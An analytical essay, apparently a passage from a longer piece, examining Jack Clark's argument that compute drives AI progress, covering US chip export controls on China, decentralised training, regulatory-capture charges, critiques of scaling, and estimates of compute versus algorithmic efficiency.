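Clark has been most emphatic about restricting compute. In June 2025 testimony recorded in the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), he asked the government to maintain and strengthen controls on the sale of advanced chips to China. "This all runs through compute," he said. He said that if China had the chips, it could build the extremely powerful AI he was forecasting, and the US would be unable to manage its misuse or accidents. He also wanted safeguards on cloud computing to keep American companies with data centres abroad from renting Chinese rivals the computing power that the government had barred those rivals from buying.

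Another witness, Thomas Mahnken of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defence think tank, supported the controls but warned that they would not be enough, because China would improve over time. He said that controls had slowed the spread of nuclear weapons because the technology was well defined and few people had it. AI chips, by contrast, are commercial products that companies sell in huge numbers. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, cited an estimate that smugglers took 100,000 advanced chips, worth about $2 billion, into China in the previous year.

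The controls also give Chinese companies a reason to build their own chips. Two months before the hearing, Clark wrote in *Import AI 409* (2025) about Pangu Ultra, a competitive but not world-leading model with 135 billion parameters that Huawei trained on 8,192 of its own Ascend chips. Training it on about 13 trillion tokens took about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, a scale the EU treats as risky. A Chinese company could therefore already complete a run of that size on Chinese-designed chips, though Clark noted that the chips still contained foreign components.

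DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the first American chip controls and could sell in China until the US tightened them in October 2023. V3 therefore shows how much a skilled team could do with chips that the rules had allowed. It is weak evidence of what the team could do without them, although some people took DeepSeek's success as proof that the controls had failed. Committee members also accused DeepSeek of distilling American models, or training on their outputs, which chip controls do not prevent.

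The gap between the two countries' models is a tougher test. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models on public benchmarks. That is surprisingly little if China is far behind in compute. Anthropic's compute spending grows about fourfold a year. At that growth rate, a laboratory with a tenth of the compute would be about 20 months behind, and one three months behind would have about 70 per cent as much compute. Either Chinese developers have more compute than the controls were meant to allow, or they make up much of the difference through better methods and copying.

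Anthropic says in a policy essay about the US and China in 2028 that democracies have a substantial lead in compute, partly because of export controls. Supporters of the controls can add that Chinese models might have caught up entirely without them, and that benchmarks compare single answers rather than how many copies of a model each country can run. Those are good reasons to keep the controls, but they support a smaller claim than Clark's testimony implied, because Chinese laboratories have still built models close to the best American ones despite the controls.

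### Training without a large data centre

All of these policies are easier to apply when the compute for a model is in one company's data centre. In 2017 Clark welcomed projects that might pool computers across the internet, and in issue 409 he considered what their success would mean for AI policy. Prime Intellect, a start-up, had begun training INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, with 18 contributors across America, Australia and northern Europe. Clark wrote that much AI policy assumes only a few organisations can gather enough compute to train powerful systems. Decentralised training could add a new kind of developer, "loose federations of organizations pooling compute".

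Clark had earlier predicted a decentralised training run for a 30-billion-parameter model by April 2025, and he counted INTELLECT-2 as a success. That run was easier than training a model of that size from scratch, because Prime Intellect used reinforcement learning to improve an existing model. In that kind of training, much of the work is generating attempts at problems, which separate machines can do without constant communication. Clark next forecast a run of 70 to 100 billion parameters by December 2025. He was right about the size and close on the date. *Covenant-72B*, a technical report of March 2026, describes a 72-billion-parameter model that participants trained from scratch over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens.

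Parameter counts make these projects look closer to the frontier than they are. Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, a twentieth of the EU's threshold and less than a hundredth of California's. Such projects can also have an organiser for regulators to hold responsible. Prime Intellect is a company, and it could carry legal duties for a run even if it owned none of the chips. Regulators would have a serious problem if federations without an organiser could train models as dangerous as the leading companies' systems. DeepSeek's efficiency makes that easier to imagine, since V3 took only about seven times as much compute as Covenant-72B.

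### Do these policies protect rich companies?

In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, responded to Clark's Berkeley speech by accusing Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, or rules that suit the company, and said this was hurting start-ups. The charge has some merit. A large company can afford lawyers and safety testers that a small one cannot, and Anthropic competes directly with the Chinese laboratories that Clark wants to deprive of chips. Clark also told the House committee that every leading AI company kept buying more compute than it had projected. Fewer sales to China could leave more chips for these companies.

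Amodei answered that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. He added that Anthropic had supported exempting companies with annual revenue below $500 million from California's law. That answers the charge well for California, where the heaviest duties apply only to companies that have high revenue and train at enormous scale. It works less well for the EU's threshold, which Clark calculated a company could cross in 2024 for about $10 million. Limits on research compute could also protect incumbents. If every company had to keep its capabilities research below 15 per cent of its compute, the company with the most chips could still do the most research.

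Public research compute works in the opposite direction, because it helps people who can't afford to compete with Anthropic. Clark argued for it, and for governments to measure AI themselves, before Anthropic had a commercial lead to protect. Neither fact rules out self-interest in the policies he has supported since. The 2021 paper recommends that governments set the objectives for measuring AI and keep the core data themselves, which is a sensible precaution against such self-interest.

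## How well has the view stood up to critics of scaling?

Clark's policies make the most sense if compute is the main input to AI progress, and critics have disputed that since 2018. Some think compute gets credit for human work, or that its growth would soon become too expensive to sustain. Others have argued that making models larger had stopped making them much better, or that improved algorithms explain much of the progress.

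### Human ingenuity behind the methods

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who once ran MIT's AI laboratory, answered Sutton's essay on the bitter lesson within about a week. In *A Better Lesson* (2019), he argued that researchers had moved human ingenuity somewhere less visible rather than replacing it with computation. His main example was the convolutional network, the type that won the 2012 ImageNet contest. Its designers knew that an object can appear anywhere in a photograph, so they built the network to apply the same filters across the whole image. Brooks thought that making a network learn this from examples would increase the computation needed for training by many orders of magnitude.

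People also choose the network and the training procedure, and they label the training data with what they want the system to learn. Brooks therefore wanted researchers to count everything a solution requires. He wrote that every success so far had needed a great deal of human ingenuity.

He was right about the human work, which AI companies now pay for. Anson Ho notes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including practice environments for reinforcement learning. Clark himself complained in 2018 that human design went unacknowledged, and his 2026 account of progress leaves room for rare human ideas.

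But even if human design is necessary, it may not explain why systems improved when they did. Convolutional networks date from the 1980s, but they did not win ImageNet until chips and datasets had grown enough to train a large one. Researchers also found the human knowledge built into these networks easier to remove than Brooks expected. In 2020 a team at Google trained a Transformer to label images without convolutional filters. With about 300 million training images, it matched the best convolutional networks and took less compute to train. With only about a million, it did worse. The built-in knowledge stopped mattering once data was plentiful, which broadly fits Sutton's argument.

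### Paying for the growth

Brooks also complained that the cost of training was putting AI research out of reach of university departments. Ryan Carey had already tried to work out when even large companies and the US government would be unable to afford it. In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million. He supposed that a technology company might spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, roughly the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google, and that the US government might spend up to $200 billion, or 1 per cent of GDP. If the trend OpenAI had found continued, companies would reach their limit by early 2023 and the government by 2024. If new hardware made compute a thousand times cheaper than expected, the trend would last only three or four years longer.

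Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser repeated the exercise in a 2022 report for CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University. If the trend continued, a single model would cost more than US GDP by June 2026. Even if the computation a dollar buys doubled every two years, the date would move only to May 2027. Chips would run out sooner, because by the end of 2025 one model would need every AI chip in every data centre for three years. Lohn and Musser expected future progress to depend far more on efficiency than on massive increases in compute.

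The trend broke before it reached any of these limits. The largest training run grew by less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021, after about ten doublings in the previous three years, according to *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling roughly every five months. The largest run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The 2018 trend would have required a run tens of thousands of times larger by then. At the chip prices Clark used in 2024, Grok 4's training would have cost about $350 million, less than 2 per cent of Carey's limit for a company.

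The forecasters were right that the old trend could not last, but Lohn and Musser were wrong about what would follow it. Growth fell far below that trend but was still massive. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens, which by the 6ND rule took 3.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Grok 4 took about 1,600 times as much.

In *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, Ben Garfinkel argued from OpenAI's figures that if compute was a main driver of progress and its growth was about to slow, then progress should slow too, and people should expect to be underwhelmed by how far it had got. Growth in compute did slow, but the results were not underwhelming. GPT-3 used only about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had three years earlier. AlphaGo Zero could play Go, while GPT-3 could write essays, translate and do some arithmetic. This poses a problem for Clark as well as Garfinkel, because the two systems used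 similar amounts of compute and most of the difference came from their methods and data. Clark could answer that GPT-3 used far more compute than earlier language models.

Clark did not answer either objection in 2018, but by the end of 2024 he was describing scarcity as something companies and countries would compete over. In *Import AI 395* (Clark, 2024), he wrote that "compute dominance" was giving way to "power dominance", an era in which those with enough electricity for their data centres would win. He cited an estimate that data centres would use between 6.7 and 12 per cent of US electricity in 2028, up from 4.4 per cent in 2023.

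Carey's limits may still arrive, several years late. Epoch AI finds that training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, the cost of the largest run would rise from $350 million in mid-2025 to more than $20 billion in late 2028 and more than $200 billion in 2030. Chip supply may become a problem sooner. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (2026). If the largest run grows fivefold a year, its share of the new chips doubles every year. Longer training times supplied about a third of the growth since 2018, and Epoch AI thinks that source could end around 2027. Manufacturers could make chips faster, but capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* forecasts that speeding up the build-out from there would take dramatic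 economic changes.

### Did scaling hit a wall?

In the same newsletter, Clark answered a more damaging objection, that extra compute had stopped producing much improvement. *Is deep learning actually hitting a wall* recounts that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus coined the phrase "deep learning is hitting a wall" in March 2022 and argued in April 2024 that language models had reached diminishing returns. In November 2024 Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and a leading advocate of scaling, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training had levelled off. Pre-training is the first and longest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic seemed to have the same trouble. The Decoder's *AI progress in 2025 will be "even more dramatic," says Anthropic co-founder* says the company had reportedly held back a large model, Opus 3.5, because the improvement did not justify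 the cost of running it.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought language models would not reach human-level intelligence at any size, because they learn mostly from text and lack a model of the physical world that they could use to plan.

Clark granted that scaling had hit a wall "in a very narrow sense", since larger models were gaining less on hard benchmarks than earlier ones had. He thought the claim was false in a larger sense because of o3, which OpenAI had just announced. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train o3 to reason at length before answering, so it could use test-time compute to improve its answers. It scored 25 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which the previous best was 2 per cent. Clark expected companies to scale both the underlying models and test-time compute in 2025, and he expected faster progress than in 2024.

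He also pointed out that the best-scoring version of o3 used 170 times as much compute as the cheaper one. The extra compute raised the score on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles, from 76 to 88 per cent, which roughly halved the errors.

Clark's reply changes what his claim is about. OpenAI's 2018 count and the 2020 scaling law both concerned training compute, and Clark conceded much of the sceptics' point about that. He kept the general claim by counting compute that developers use elsewhere. If longer reasoning had stopped helping, he could have counted the compute used by larger teams of AI agents next, so it is hard to think of a result that would have refuted him.

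Test-time compute also became this useful only because researchers found a new way to train models. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists an estimate by Ho and Arden Berg that reasoning models were as big an improvement as the Transformer on at least some benchmarks. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on the later stages of training a smaller model. Clark had expected companies to enlarge the underlying models as well.

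I think the wider claim would still be useful if it came with a number, such as how much a given model's score should rise when its compute increases tenfold.

Clark predicted that progress would speed up rather than stop, so a general halt in 2025 or 2026 would have proved him wrong.

Progress did not halt. In March 2026 ARC Prize launched the third version of its ARC-AGI test, which requires players to work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments. People could solve all the environments, but the best models then scored under 1 per cent. By November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

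That rise is very hard to reconcile with the claim that progress has hit a wall, but it is little evidence of what caused the progress. At fivefold growth a year, training compute would have roughly tripled in those eight months. The added compute may have carried the models past some threshold, or better training may account for most of the rise. The two setups used the same model, so the 30-point gap between them came from changes to what surrounded it. Some of that is the human engineering Brooks had in mind, although the adapted setup may also have let the model use more compute.

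The Navier–Stokes result is better evidence for Clark. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, Live Science (2026) reports in *"Why would you ruin your career?"*. That is 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of work for one agent running without a break. OpenAI could do that work in four days because it had the chips. Nobody has published what 100 or 1,000 agents would have achieved, so the case doesn't show how results grow with compute.

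The origin of the method is also disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took it up after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge, relying heavily on AI, released a proof of the case with no outside force. The two mathematicians had gone further by directing AI systems than the 10,000 agents had, which suggests that human direction could still substitute for a lot of compute.

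In his October 2025 speech, Clark expected spending on AI training infrastructure to reach hundreds of billions of dollars in 2026. Total capital spending on AI has passed that level, but much of it pays for serving customers, so the total doesn't show whether his forecast about training was right. In March 2025 he had also forecast what AI systems would be able to do in late 2026 or early 2027. Besides the comparison with Nobel Prize winners, Willison records that Clark expected the systems to navigate every interface a person uses, reason on their own through complex tasks for long periods, and operate drones or robots.

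The forecast has come true in mathematics, since a Millennium Prize problem is well beyond what most prize-winning scientists could solve. The 88-hour run also meets any reasonable standard for long, independent reasoning. The physical part of the forecast is further behind. Clark's evidence in October 2026 was that AI was running laboratory equipment remotely, which is a narrower skill than operating robots in general. LeCun's doubt was mainly about the physical world, so a proof about fluids does not resolve it.

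### How much of the gain comes from better algorithms?

A critic can accept that AI has improved enormously and still credit much of the improvement to better algorithms. In OpenAI's *AI and efficiency*, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who thanked Clark for his comments, measured the contribution of algorithms by tracking how much compute it took to reach a fixed level of performance. By 2019, researchers could train a network to AlexNet's level on ImageNet with 44 times less compute than in 2012, a halving about every 16 months.

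This can be set against OpenAI's earlier count. A developer who doubles compute, or who halves the compute a result requires, gets the same benefit, so doublings of either kind can be added together. Compute doubled every 3.4 months, or about 3.5 times a year. Efficiency doubled every 16 months, or 0.75 times a year. Compute's share of the total is then:

$$\frac{3.5}{3.5 + 0.75} \approx 82\%$$

The sum is fragile because it compares the largest runs in all of AI with efficiency on one image test, and efficiency improved faster elsewhere. In translation, the Transformer used 61 times less compute to beat a system from three years earlier, which means efficiency doubled about twice a year. Using that rate reduces compute's share to 64 per cent. Measuring efficiency at a fixed level of performance also leaves out the ideas that first made a result possible, which OpenAI thought usually represented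 more conceptual progress than later savings did.

Newer figures are much less favourable to compute. Its growth has slowed to fivefold a year, or 2.3 doublings, while estimates of yearly gains in algorithmic efficiency have risen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the gain at two to six times a year. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Dario Amodei's 2025 guess was about four times. Ho's best guess is ten times, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between two and 50.

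| Yearly gain in efficiency | Source of the figure | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | low end for *International AI Safety Report 2026* and Epoch AI | 70% |
| 4× | Amodei's guess | 54% |
| 6× | high end for *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 47% |
| 10× | best guess of Epoch AI | 41% |
| 50× | high end for Epoch AI | 29% |

Ho's best guess is that compute contributes less than everything else combined, including algorithms and data. Ho suspects that better data accounts for much of the rest. But producing some of that data also takes compute, as when developers distil a large "teacher" model into a small one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's abilities with 3 per cent of the training compute. This is classed as an efficiency gain in the estimate, although the teacher had to be trained first.

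Adding doublings also assumes that an algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They removed modern improvements from small Transformers one at a time and found that most saved less than half the compute. They also compared Transformers with LSTMs, a type of network common in language models before 2017. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly poor loss and 29 times as much to reach a better one, so the Transformer's advantage grew with scale.

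Gundlach and colleagues then extended their curves to the compute budgets of 2023. They estimated that algorithms had become 3,360 times more efficient since 2012, measured against the LSTM. The move to Transformers and the later discovery that developers should increase data as fast as model size together accounted for 88 per cent of that gain on a logarithmic scale. Both changes improve efficiency much more in large runs. For a small run of 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, the decade's algorithmic progress may have raised efficiency only about 20-fold.

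If this is right, the 82 per cent and 41 per cent figures both rest on a division that can't be made cleanly, and a slowdown in compute would also slow algorithmic progress. People invented the Transformer, as Brooks would insist, but most of its advantage appeared only when developers had the compute to exploit it. Researchers at the University of Chicago reached a related conclusion in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, finding that the largest algorithmic advances of the past took a lot of compute to develop and test.

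The evidence is thin, however. Gundlach's team trained models of at most 29 million parameters, did not test better data, and stopped at innovations from 2023. Epoch AI points out that the team extrapolated its results across about five orders of magnitude of compute. Ho also notes that models improved over the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by algorithms that need scale.
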